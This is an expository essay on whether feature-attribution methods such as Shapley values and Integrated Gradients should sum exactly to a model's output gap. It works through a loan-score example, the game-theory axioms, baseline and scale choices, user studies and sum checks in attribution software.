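# Whether feature attributions should sum exactly to the model's prediction

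## What it means for attributions to sum to the prediction

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each of the model's inputs, called features, a positive or negative number for its part in the prediction. If a model computes a credit score from facts about an applicant, for instance, each fact gets a number. Several of the best-known methods, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, guarantee that these numbers add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and some point of comparison. Banzhaf values, which weight a feature's effects differently from Shapley values, and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, do not guarantee this. Their numbers can add up to something else when features act jointly, and researchers disagree about whether that is a defect.

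A small loan model makes the dispute concrete. It scores an applicant as follows:

$$\text{score} = 600 + 10I + 20H + 6A + 12\,IHC$$

Here $I$ stands for income, $H$ for credit history, $A$ for account age and $C$ for collateral. Each letter equals 1 when the feature has the applicant's actual value and 0 when it has a reference value, such as that of a typical past applicant. The score is 648 when all four equal 1. Income, history and account age each have their own term. Collateral affects the score only through the last term, an interaction that adds 12 points when income, history and collateral all have the applicant's values.

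### The baseline and the output gap

Income can only raise a score relative to some other score, so an attribution needs a reference input, called the baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace this need to the way people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For an image classifier, they suggest a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, such as an input of all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data or a blurred copy of the image. An attribution can also use many reference inputs, in which case the model's average output over them replaces its output at a single point.

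The output gap is the model's output for the input being explained minus its output at the baseline. For the loan applicant, it is 648 − 600 = 48. A different baseline would give a different gap to explain.

### The removal game

To divide the 48 points among the features, most of the methods in the dispute use the model's output when some features are missing. The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, where each coalition of players earns a payoff. Here the features are the players. The removal game is the function $v(S)$ that gives the model's output, measured from the baseline, when only the features in the set $S$ keep their actual values. In the loan example, $v$ is 0 for the empty set, 10 for income alone, 30 for income and history, 42 for income, history and collateral, and 48 for all four features.

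A trained model usually cannot run with an input left blank, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value. One common method is to use the baseline value, as in the loan example. The other is to use values from a data set and average the resulting predictions. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that this averaging is equivalent to playing one substitution game for each reference input and averaging the results, so the same arithmetic applies to both methods.

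One variant of averaging uses only the data points that match the applicant on the features kept, which can change the attributions a good deal. Merrick and Taly give the example of a model that recommends movers for hire and uses only the candidate's sex. In their invented population, nine in ten candidates are male and every good lifter is male. For a man who lifts well, the model outputs 1, which is 0.1 above the average. Averaging without matching attributes the whole 0.1 to sex. With matching, sex and lifting get 0.05 each, even though the model never uses lifting, because a good lifter is certain to be male. Both sets of attributions sum to 0.1, so an exact sum is not evidence that the removal game was sensible.

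### The equality and its names

Write $\phi_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$, $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $x'$ for the baseline and $N$ for the set of all features. The requirement under dispute is

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x') = v(N).$$

With an averaged baseline, the average output replaces $f(x')$.

Game theorists call this requirement efficiency, a name that goes back to the 1953 paper in which Lloyd Shapley introduced his value for cooperative games. Efficiency here means that the players divide the whole payoff among themselves, not that the computation is fast.

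Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same equation in several ways and gave it a new name each time. DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a neural network, is designed to satisfy it. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first DeepLIFT preprint, calls it "summation to δ", and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) calls it "summation-to-delta". The delta is the difference between a neuron's activation and its activation on the reference input.

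Sundararajan and his co-authors call this property completeness. Their method integrates the model's slope with respect to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the results sum to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points, provided the model is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere.

The name local accuracy comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who introduced SHAP, a widely used family of attributions based on Shapley values. They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right,

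$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the baseline output and each $z'_i$ is 1 or 0 according to whether feature $i$ is present. Local accuracy means that $g$ gives the same output as the real model for the one input under explanation.

The term "additivity" also causes confusion. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) equates local accuracy with "additivity" in game theory, but game theorists normally use that word for a different axiom, about adding two games together. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) uses the standard pairing, "local accuracy (or efficiency)".

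### Calculating Shapley values

A feature's marginal contribution is the change in $v$ when it joins a set of other features. Collateral's marginal contribution is 12 if income and history are already present, and 0 otherwise. A feature's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the features can be added.

The four features can be ordered in 24 ways. Account age adds 6 points wherever it comes in the order, so only the relative order of the other three matters. Each row below therefore represents four of the 24 orders.

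| Order of I, H and C | Income | History | Collateral | Account age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, H, C | 10 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 48 |
| H, I, C | 10 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 48 |
| I, C, H | 10 | 32 | 0 | 6 | 48 |
| C, I, H | 10 | 32 | 0 | 6 | 48 |
| H, C, I | 22 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 48 |
| C, H, I | 22 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 48 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 14 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 48 |

Whichever of the three features is added last gets the 12 joint points. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 4 of these points on average. The table also shows why Shapley values satisfy efficiency in every game. Adding the features one by one moves the output from the baseline to the full prediction, so the steps in any order sum to the difference between the two. Shapley values average these steps over all orders, so they sum to the same difference.

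The same values come out of a formula over sets in place of orders. With $M$ features,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Each possible size of $S$ gets the same total weight, $1/M$, split equally among the sets of that size. Collateral contributes 12 when it joins {I, H}, which has weight 1/12, and when it joins {I, H, A}, which has weight 1/4. Its attribution is 12 × (1/12 + 1/4) = 4, as before.

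In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described his value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". That description does not specify how to form the coalition. Adding players in a random order makes every coalition size equally likely and gives values that sum exactly to the total. Drawing every coalition with equal probability instead gives the Banzhaf values, which need not sum to the total.

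The exact sum also guarantees less than the name "local accuracy" may suggest. With the loan applicant's Shapley values, Lundberg and Lee's small model is 600 + 14I + 24H + 6A + 4C. It matches the actual model for the full application (648) and at the baseline (600), but with collateral removed it gives 644, while the actual model gives 636.

### The other axioms and Shapley's theorem

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable recipe among many. The case for it rests on a theorem about four axioms, of which efficiency is one. The others are:

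- Null player: a feature that never changes $v$ receives zero. If the lender also recorded the applicant's favourite colour and the model ignored it, the colour would get nothing.
- Symmetry: two features with the same marginal contributions to every set receive the same attribution.
- Linearity: the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each. If a lender adds the outputs of two models, the attributions add as well.

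Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. The loan score shows how the proof works. Linearity lets us split the score into its four terms and deal with each separately. In the game that consists of 10I alone, the other three features are null players and get zero, so efficiency gives income the full 10. By the same reasoning, history gets 20 and account age gets 6. In the game 12IHC, account age is the null player, and symmetry gives equal shares to income, history and collateral. Efficiency requires those shares to sum to 12, so each is 4. Adding up the pieces again gives 14 for income, 24 for history, 6 for account age and 4 for collateral. Every removal game is a sum of such terms, at most one for each set of features and some of which may be negative, so the argument applies to any model. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends.

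Without efficiency the other three axioms settle much less. Doubling every Shapley value, for example, would satisfy all of them.

Shapley's original list of axioms was shorter. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives a version in which efficiency applies to any group of players that already determines every payoff, and requires the members' values to sum to what the group earns. Adding a null player to such a group leaves its earnings unchanged, so that player's value must be zero. The 1953 axiom therefore required both an exact sum and zero value for null players. The argument here needs the modern version, which states the two requirements separately, because critics of the exact sum generally want to drop it and still give nothing to features that have no effect.

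The linearity axiom relates several games, but someone explaining a loan decision has only one. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, reduced this difficulty by proving that the axioms single out a game's Shapley value even when applied only to the games generated by its subgames, which are the same game restricted to fewer players.

Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley value differently, adapting a 1985 theorem of Young. They replace linearity with consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, its attribution should not fall. They keep efficiency, which they call local accuracy. They conclude that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both, but this doesn't settle which of the two to give up. Semivalues average a feature's marginal contributions,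 using weights that depend only on how many other features are already present. They all satisfy consistency, since an average cannot fall when none of its parts does, but the Shapley value is the only semivalue that guarantees the attributions sum to the prediction.

Efficiency alone doesn't determine the attribution method either. Integrated Gradients also depends on the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input, which the removal game leaves out. If the letters in the loan formula can take any value from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers as the Shapley value, because the 12 joint points again split into three shares of 4. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods differ for the function min(x₁, x₂). With a baseline of zero and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, the output gap is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value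 along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley attributions also sum to 1, but each feature gets one half because neither raises the minimum without the other.

### Where the methods agree

Suppose the lender deletes the joint term and scores applicants by 600 + 10I + 20H + 6A. The output gap is now 36. Income adds 10 points whatever other features are present, so any weighted average of its marginal contributions is 10. By the same reasoning, history gets 20, account age 6 and collateral 0, and the four attributions sum to 36. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that when the game is additive, this holds for every attribution that takes such an average. ("Efficiency" in the title means statistical precision.) Banzhaf values are such averages, and so is occlusion, which puts all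 the weight on the set of all other features. Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers, because income's total effect along the line is 10 however the other features change.

The condition applies to the removal game as well as the model. The hiring model above uses a single feature and so has no interactions, but averaging over matching data creates an interaction. Sex alone and lifting alone each raise the expected prediction by 0.1, and the two together also raise it by 0.1, so the interaction term is −0.1. Substituting baseline values or averaging without matching does not add interactions that the model lacks.

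When the 12 joint points are restored, the methods disagree again, but only over those points. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, Banzhaf values and occlusion all give account age 6, and all start from 10 for income, 20 for history and 0 for collateral. They can differ in how much of the joint 12 they add to each of those last three features. If the additions total 12, the attributions sum to 48, which is the output gap. Otherwise, they miss the gap by the difference between the total added and 12. The question is whether every attribution method should have to satisfy $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$.

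## The argument that attributions should account for the whole output gap

The usual case for an exact sum treats an explanation as a set of accounts. The applicant's score is 48 points above the baseline, so anyone who asks why should receive an account of all 48 points. The argument has three premises:

1. There is a definite quantity to explain, namely the output gap.
2. An explanation that leaves out part of this quantity, or counts part of it twice, is defective.
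3. Numbers in the model's own units are more useful than a ranking of the features.

Together, these three premises lead to efficiency. They all seem safe to assume for the loan score, where a lender compares one number with one baseline, but they need more justification in other cases.

### A total that depends on the baseline

The simplest rule would be for attributions to sum to the prediction itself, 648 in the loan example, with no baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that no method can always do this if it also gives zero to features that never affect the output. Their proof needs only a constant model. Suppose a lender's model returns 600 for every applicant. No feature affects the output, so every attribution is zero, yet the attributions would have to sum to 600. A baseline removes the contradiction, because a constant model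 has an output gap of zero.

So the argument needs a baseline, but the model does not determine which one. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both assign one half to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. The prediction and the gap are the same in both cases.

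In the loan example, a new baseline can also change the gap. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone with the same income and credit history who scores 630. The gap falls from 48 to 18. Account age still gets 6, but collateral now gets 12 instead of 4 because the new baseline already has the other two features its effect depends on.

### A total that depends on the scale

Many classifiers add up the effects of features on one scale and then convert the result to another. The first scale is often log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. For example, if a model's log-odds are −4 at the baseline and two features each add 2, the log-odds rise to −2 and then to 0. These three values correspond to probabilities of 0.018, 0.119 and 0.5. If a lender approves applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.5, the decision is a third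 output.

| Output | Gap | Each feature alone | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.482 | 0.101 | 0.280 |
| Decision (1 = approve) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. The features do not interact in log-odds, but interaction accounts for more than half of the gap in probability and all of the gap in the decision. This is because the curve from log-odds to probability is steepest at a probability of 0.5, so the second step of 2 in log-odds raises the probability much more than the first.

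Whether the methods give different attributions therefore depends on the scale. Shapley values, Banzhaf values and occlusion all give each feature 2 in log-odds. In probability, Shapley values give each feature 0.241, and these attributions sum to the gap, while occlusion gives each feature 0.381, for a total of 0.762.

The two features in this example are interchangeable, so a change of scale cannot alter their order. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied a model where it can. The model turns a linear score into a probability and has two independent, normally distributed features with different variances. They derived the Shapley values for the linear score, the probability and the accept-or-reject decision. Which feature matters most, and even whether a feature helped or hurt, can depend on which of these three outputs is explained.

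In one of their results, a person's two features are both exactly average. The gap in the linear score is zero, and so are both attributions. When the output is a probability instead, both attributions are positive whenever the average score is above zero. With an average score of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their formulas for a probit model (one that converts scores to probabilities with the normal distribution function) give attributions of 0.135 and 0.048, which sum to the gap of 0.183. The gap arises because the conversion is curved, so people spread around this average have a lower mean probability than someone exactly at it. Learning each feature's value removes some of that spread.

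In one comparison in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the most important features ranked in a different order for log-odds than for probability.

Anyone averaging over reference inputs must also decide whether to average the model's outputs before or after converting them to another scale. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, given the features kept. The average of the log-odds is 2. The average of the two probabilities is 0.741, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.05. The two procedures define different removal games, so efficient attributions can sum to different totals even when both totals are in log-odds.

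### Models with several outputs

Suppose the lender's model also sets an interest rate, and the applicant's rate is 1.2 percentage points below the baseline. The two gaps to explain, 48 points and −1.2 percentage points, have no common unit. One might hope for a joint attribution of both outputs.

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that if attributions satisfy efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom across all outputs at once, the attributions for each output must depend on that output alone. The reasoning is the same as for a single score. Suppose income, history and collateral together add 12 points to the score and cut the rate by 0.3 percentage points. Symmetry and efficiency then give each feature 4 points and −0.1 percentage points, and linearity extends the result to the whole model.

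This proof relies heavily on efficiency. For example, a rule that adds one tenth of each feature's interest-rate attribution to its score attribution still satisfies the other three axioms, but the score attributions no longer sum to 48.

Biccari and colleagues present the result as conditional. An analyst could, for example, combine the outputs into one weighted total and attribute that, but would have to choose the weights, which may have no natural values. In the paper's experiment, the outputs are a person's age, an index of metabolic risk and biological sex.

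### Whether stating the choices is enough

Defenders of the exact sum can reply that the gap is well defined once the analyst has stated the output, the scale and the baseline. In the example above, the gap is 4 in log-odds and 0.482 in probability, and each value is correct on its own scale. Sarpong and Commey similarly regard both attributions in their x₁x₂ example as valid answers to different questions, and they propose a checklist of assumptions for researchers to report.

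How a prediction will be used often settles which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran note that a bank may use probabilities to estimate its expected default rate, and the accept-or-reject output to decide on an application. The purpose can also determine the baseline. To explain a refusal of credit, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* uses an applicant who would have passed as its reference.

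I think the reply supports only a weaker premise than the original one, namely that there is a definite quantity to explain for each stated comparison. An analyst could still try several baselines and report the most convenient one, and the attributions would sum exactly every time. Dropping the efficiency requirement would not help, because Banzhaf values and occlusion, which don't satisfy it, use the same removal game and so depend on the same choices.

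### Omission and double counting

An omission is easiest to recognise when only one feature differs from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output gap is 1. A method that uses only the slope at the input gives x an attribution of zero, because the slope there is zero, even though only x changed. Sundararajan and colleagues think every attribution method should avoid this failure, and efficiency prevents it by requiring the attributions to sum to 1.

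This example supports some form of accounting for the gap, but it doesn't favour Shapley values over the alternatives. When only one feature differs from the baseline, there are no joint effects, so Banzhaf values and occlusion also give that feature the whole gap. Sarpong and Commey point out that when several features differ, an exact sum guarantees only that at least one of them receives a nonzero attribution.

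The methods differ in how they treat joint effects. If each feature in the loan example gets only what it adds by itself, the attributions are 10, 20, 0 and 6 for income, history, collateral and account age. They sum to 36 and omit the 12 joint points. Occlusion gives 22, 32, 12 and 6, which sum to 72 because it counts the joint points three times. Neither set of numbers correctly divides the 48 points.

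However, neither set of attributions has to divide up a total. Occlusion's 12 for collateral is exactly how far the score would fall if the lender removed collateral and kept the rest, and the 22 for income is the fall from removing only income. These are separate hypothetical changes, and their effects need not sum to the effect of making all the changes together. The premise about omission and double counting is convincing for explanations that claim to divide the gap, but it does not show that an explanation must divide it, which is what much of the disagreement over efficiency is about.

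Efficiency is also a weaker requirement than the comparison with accounting suggests. A rule that gave all 48 points to account age would satisfy it. Good bookkeeping has to put each amount in the right place, which efficiency can't ensure without other requirements.

### Efficiency without Shapley's other axioms

Even so, some researchers regard efficiency as the one axiom worth keeping. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that Shapley's axioms as a whole do little to justify his value as a method of explanation, because they govern only how a rule combines the values of a removal game. The axioms do not help anyone choose the game, and no rule can correct for a badly chosen game. In the hiring example with matching data, the attributions satisfy all four axioms and still credit a feature that the model never uses.

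They make an exception for efficiency because it ties the attributions to the quantity under study. In their procedure, an analyst first chooses that quantity, such as a prediction or the variance of a model's outputs, and then chooses a removal game whose value equals it when all features are present. They consider the last step, choosing a rule for dividing the quantity, less important than the choice of game.

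They describe two large families of efficient rules. Rules in the first, which game theorists call the Weber set, average each feature's marginal contributions over orders of the features. Shapley values weight all orders equally, but other rules in this family let the analyst make some orders more likely than others. An analyst with a causal theory might prefer orders that put causes before their effects, as some earlier researchers proposed.

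The second family, the Harsanyi set, starts from the interaction terms. The analyst divides each term among the features in it, using nonnegative shares that sum to one. A term that involves a single feature goes entirely to that feature. Equal shares produce the Shapley values.

Both families contain many rules that give exact sums for the loan applicant:

| Rule | Income | History | Collateral | Account age | Sum |
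|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders equally likely, or equal shares (Shapley) | 14 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Only orders in which collateral comes last | 10 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 48 |
| Joint points shared by income and history only | 16 | 26 | 0 | 6 | 48 |

Collateral gets between 0 and 12 points depending on the rule, so efficiency alone does not determine the Shapley values. Choosing among these rules means choosing how to divide joint effects.

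Il Idrissi and colleagues also give an example where the choice of efficient rule determines whether an irrelevant feature gets credit. The model is X₁ + X₂, and the quantity being divided is the variance of its output. The model does not use a third feature, X₃, which has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. Their formulas for the Shapley values give X₁ 34% of the variance, X₂ 50% and X₃ 16%. Another efficient rule, proportional marginal effects, also divides up the whole variance but gives X₁ and X₂ 50% each and X₃ nothing.

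This defence of efficiency is an argument about the purpose of attribution, and no theorem or experiment supports it. It assumes that the analyst wants to decompose a quantity. Occlusion is also tied to that quantity, since it measures how far the quantity falls when each feature is missing.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They find the combination of efficiency and zero attributions for irrelevant features too restrictive, and keep only linearity among the standard axioms. This is partly because of a theorem about smooth models. If a method satisfies all three requirements and a continuity condition, its attributions for a nearly linear model must stay close to the model's slope times each feature's distance from the baseline.

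Their own approach builds attributions from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version with two features, each between 0 and 1, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the other varies. For a model that always returns 600, both features would get 600. These attributions measure something coherent, but they would be a strange explanation of why an applicant scored 600.

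### Attributions in the model's own units

Sundararajan and colleagues call an exact sum "clearly desirable" when people use a model's score as a number, and not just to pick the top label. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from people's credit features. A customer whose premium is $48 above the baseline pays the full $48, and a list of the most important features would not show how much each one adds. The exact score matters less for an image classifier that only has to name the object in a photograph. Some critics go further and argue that only the ranking of features matters in practice.

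This is a good argument for attributions in dollars or points, but attributions can be in those units without summing to the gap. Occlusion's 12 for collateral is in score points too. Efficiency also lets a lender treat the attributions as parts of a whole and say that credit history accounts for 24 of the 48 points, or half the gap. Occlusion gives history 32 points, which is two thirds of the gap, and income 22, which is nearly half, so the two together exceed it.

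Attributions that sum exactly to the output gap may not show how the score would move if several features changed together. Income and history have Shapley values of 14 and 24, so together they account for 38 of the 48 points. But if only those two features keep the applicant's values, the score rises by 30, and if the lender removes both from the full application, it falls by 42. The 38 depends on how the Shapley rule divides the points that features produce jointly. Finding the effect of a particular change requires running the model with that change.

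### Plots that show the addition

Much of efficiency's intuitive appeal comes from the charts people use to display Shapley values. A waterfall plot starts at the baseline output and stacks one bar per feature, each starting where the last ended. As *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains, the stack ends at the prediction because the values sum to the output gap. A force plot shows the same numbers as sections of a single bar, with positive and negative contributions meeting at the prediction.

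For the loan applicant, a waterfall plot with the smallest bars first would rise from 600 to 604 with collateral, 610 with account age, 624 with income and 648 with history. With occlusion's attributions, the plot would end at 672, which is 24 points above the model's prediction. Waterfall plots therefore depend on efficiency, which lets a reader see at a glance that the bars account for the whole gap.

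The intermediate points are easy to misread as the model's scores for those sets of features, which are actually 600, 606 and 616.

The choice of scale also affects the plot. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* includes a person whose predicted log-odds of earning at least $50,000 a year are −6.75, a probability of about 0.1%. The bars sum correctly in log-odds, but a reader cannot convert them to probabilities one by one. With more than two classes, each feature has one attribution per class, and an ordinary waterfall plot no longer works.

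### Whether people expect or benefit from an exact sum

If people naturally explain outcomes by dividing them up, that would be some evidence for the accounting view. The developers of SHAP ran three small studies relevant to this.

Lundberg and Lee recruited people online and asked them to assign credit in two situations. One was a sickness score that was higher when only one of two symptoms was present. The other was a story about three men who earned money based on the highest score any of them achieved. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with DeepLIFT or LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a prediction. DeepLIFT's attributions are also designed to sum exactly to the output gap, so that property cannot explain SHAP's advantage over DeepLIFT.

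In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 people saw a small decision tree for disease risk and divided the credit between fever and cough. They could enter any numbers, so this comes closest of the three to testing whether people produce exact sums without being told to. The most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. But the study was meant to find out which split people prefer. Shapley and Banzhaf values are also always identical when there are only two features, so this task could not distinguish between them.

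*Explainable AI for Trees* extended the approach to four simple models with three symptoms, again with no constraint on the numbers. The 33 participants' answers matched the Shapley values. Here too the researchers asked people to allocate blame for a score, and the word "allocate" suggests a fixed total to share out. People might give quite different numbers if asked how much each symptom mattered.

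Other studies looked at whether people can use the explanations. The most relevant is *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), which showed 438 people a loan model's decisions through one of six displays and asked what the model would decide, which feature had the most influence and which features pushed towards yes or no. Average comprehension scores were 41.2 for LIME's display, 39.7 for SHAP waterfall plots, 38.7 for force plots and 36.3 for a table of contributions. Two displays that left readers to infer the size of each feature's effect scored 23.9 and 23.0.

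Stating the effects clearly seems to have helped a great deal. Stacking the bars so that they visibly reach the prediction brought no obvious benefit over LIME's separate bars. But the researchers standardised the contribution values across displays, using SHAP's ordering by default, so the study compared ways of drawing the numbers and did not test whether it is better for the numbers to sum to the prediction. None of the comprehension questions required people to add anything up.

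Many readers also seem never to get as far as the arithmetic. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants found SHAP's plots very confusing, partly because of the number of bars. The scaling also misled them, because the bars were long even when every contribution was small. Among the experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, one thought SHAP plots made the model understandable, two thought they might mislead, and some suggested that plain text would be better for consumers.

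*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) tested whether SHAP explanations helped people process alerts and found no significant effect. But the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from roughly halving the odds of success to multiplying them by 2.6.

None of these studies directly tests whether people expect or benefit from an exact sum. To test this, researchers could show two groups the same loan decision in the same format, one with Shapley values of 14, 24, 4 and 6 and the other with occlusion's 22, 32, 12 and 6. They could ask both groups what the score would be without collateral, and how much of the 48-point gap collateral accounts for. Occlusion should help more with the first question and Shapley values with the second, so the results would also show how much the benefit of an exact sum depends on what people want to know.

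## What an exact sum lets an auditor check

Ordinary readers may never add up the numbers in an explanation, but an auditor can. Efficiency gives the auditor an equation to test, which seems to make exact attributions easier to audit. How much the equation helps depends on what the auditor wants to know:

- Computation: did the software calculate the attributions correctly?
- Reconciliation: does the explanation match the score or decision on record?
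- Reliance: do the attributions show which features the model depends on?

### The additivity check in SHAP

To check the loan applicant's Shapley values, a program can add 14, 24, 4 and 6 to the baseline score of 600 and compare the result with the model's output of 648. The SHAP software library does this by default for tree models, and its developers say the check takes little time and can catch unforeseen errors. The library also runs a similar check by default for neural networks.

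For tree models, the automatic check runs only when SHAP explains the model's raw output, before any conversion to a probability. Attributions on the probability scale should also sum exactly, but a lender who asks for them doesn't get the check.

Computers round numbers, so any such check needs a tolerance. One of SHAP's tests, in a copy hosted by the software-security company Snyk, requires the total to be within 0.000001 of a tree model's prediction. If the tolerance is too strict, correct attributions fail the check. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the developers introduced the checks in November 2019 and fixed a tolerance that was too tight a month later. In March 2025, they fixed another problem with tight tolerances and a failure caused by integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for its allotted space.

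In May 2026, SHAP's developers corrected its GPU code for some models with several classes. The code had not preserved each class's starting value, so the attributions' total differed from the prediction by an offset. When a check fails, an auditor still has to find out whether the fault lies in the attributions, the baseline or the check itself.

### The convergence check for Integrated Gradients

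Software usually approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients by calculating the model's slope at a limited number of points between the baseline and the input. The resulting attributions may not sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and the discrepancy gives some idea of the numerical error. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum against that difference and using more points if the two don't match. They found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%.

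The loan score shows how this works. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the applicant, the slope with respect to collateral is 12α². A simple approximation averages the slopes at equally spaced points, the last of which is the applicant's own input:

| Steps | Income | History | Collateral | Account age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 32 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| 10 | 14.62 | 24.62 | 4.62 | 6 | 49.86 |
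| 50 | 14.12 | 24.12 | 4.12 | 6 | 48.36 |
| 100 | 14.06 | 24.06 | 4.06 | 6 | 48.18 |
| Exact integral | 14 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 48 |

With 10 steps the sum is 3.9% too high, which is within 5%, but collateral's attribution is more than 15% too high. An auditor who checks only the sum can therefore miss a much larger relative error in one feature.

Captum, a library of attribution methods for neural networks, uses 50 steps by default. It also chooses the points by a more accurate rule, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which would give the exact answer for the loan score with only two points. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the software returns the discrepancy, called the convergence delta, only if the user asks for it. In an introductory Captum example, the deltas for two inputs are about 0.0000002 and −0.0000005.

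An auditor can also check each attribution, as well as the total, by comparing the attributions with those from a calculation that uses many more steps. In a sample report on an image classifier, Sarpong and Commey use 200 steps and give the error relative to a 2,000-step calculation.

### An error that the sum revealed

A sum check can find mistakes that are otherwise hard to see. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a library that analyses models of DNA sequences, demonstrates this with a neural network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds. The tutorial uses a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference sequences and needs a special rule for nonlinear layers. The software keeps a list of the layers the rule applies to. If a user adds a nonlinear layer that isn't on the list, the software treats it as linear and calculates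 the wrong attributions.

In the tutorial's example, the attributions differed from the output gap by 0.66 to 1.40 across 20 reference sequences. After the author added the layer to the list, every discrepancy fell below 0.000001.

The wrong attributions looked plausible. When the author inserted a weaker version of the binding site into the DNA, the wrong attributions still highlighted it, while the corrected ones did not. The model predicted no clear binding pattern there, so someone who looked only at the uncorrected plot could have overestimated the binding strength.

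The author's rule of thumb is that discrepancies routinely above 0.01 suggest a missing layer, while rounding usually produces 0.001 or less. Rounding errors were larger on a GPU than on a CPU, so GPU calculations may need a looser threshold.

Captum produced the same wrong attributions in this example without a warning. It also gave a false alarm for a different output, reporting discrepancies of roughly −2.3 to −3.8 even though its attributions agreed with tangermeme's. Captum had calculated these discrepancies after applying a correction for the way the model encodes DNA, which changes the total. Software should therefore test the sum before it adjusts the attributions for display or interpretation.

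### Errors that leave the total unchanged

Suppose a programming error swaps the attributions for income and history. Income now gets 24 points and history 14, while collateral and account age keep their 4 and 6. The total is still 48, so the check passes, even though the wrong feature is listed as the most important.

Checking the sum of four attributions does not verify each one. An auditor who already knew that three were correct could use the sum to check the fourth. Otherwise, incorrect attributions will pass the check whenever their errors cancel out.

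Some approximations always have errors that a sum check cannot detect. SHAP's tree software has offered a fast option that considers only one order of the features. If that order were income, history, collateral, account age, the loan attributions would be 10, 20, 12 and 6. Collateral would get three times its Shapley value, but the total would still be correct. SHAP's developers warn that this option gives too much weight to splits low in a tree.

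Estimating Shapley values from a random sample of orders raises the same problem. The estimates sum to 48 whether the sample contains one order or a thousand. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression-based estimator, imposes the correct sum as a constraint. Other estimators add a correction at the end to restore it. For all of these, checking the sum can reveal only coding mistakes, not sampling error. Sarpong and Commey similarly point out that when completeness is used to evaluate attributions, methods that guarantee it pass trivially. An auditor can better see how much the estimates vary by repeating the calculation with different random samples.

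A poor choice of reference inputs can also pass the check. For neural networks, SHAP compares the prediction with the average output over background samples the user supplies. Its developers say 100 samples give a good estimate of that average and 1,000 a very good one. But attributions based on five unusual applicants can still sum exactly to the difference between the prediction and those applicants' average score.

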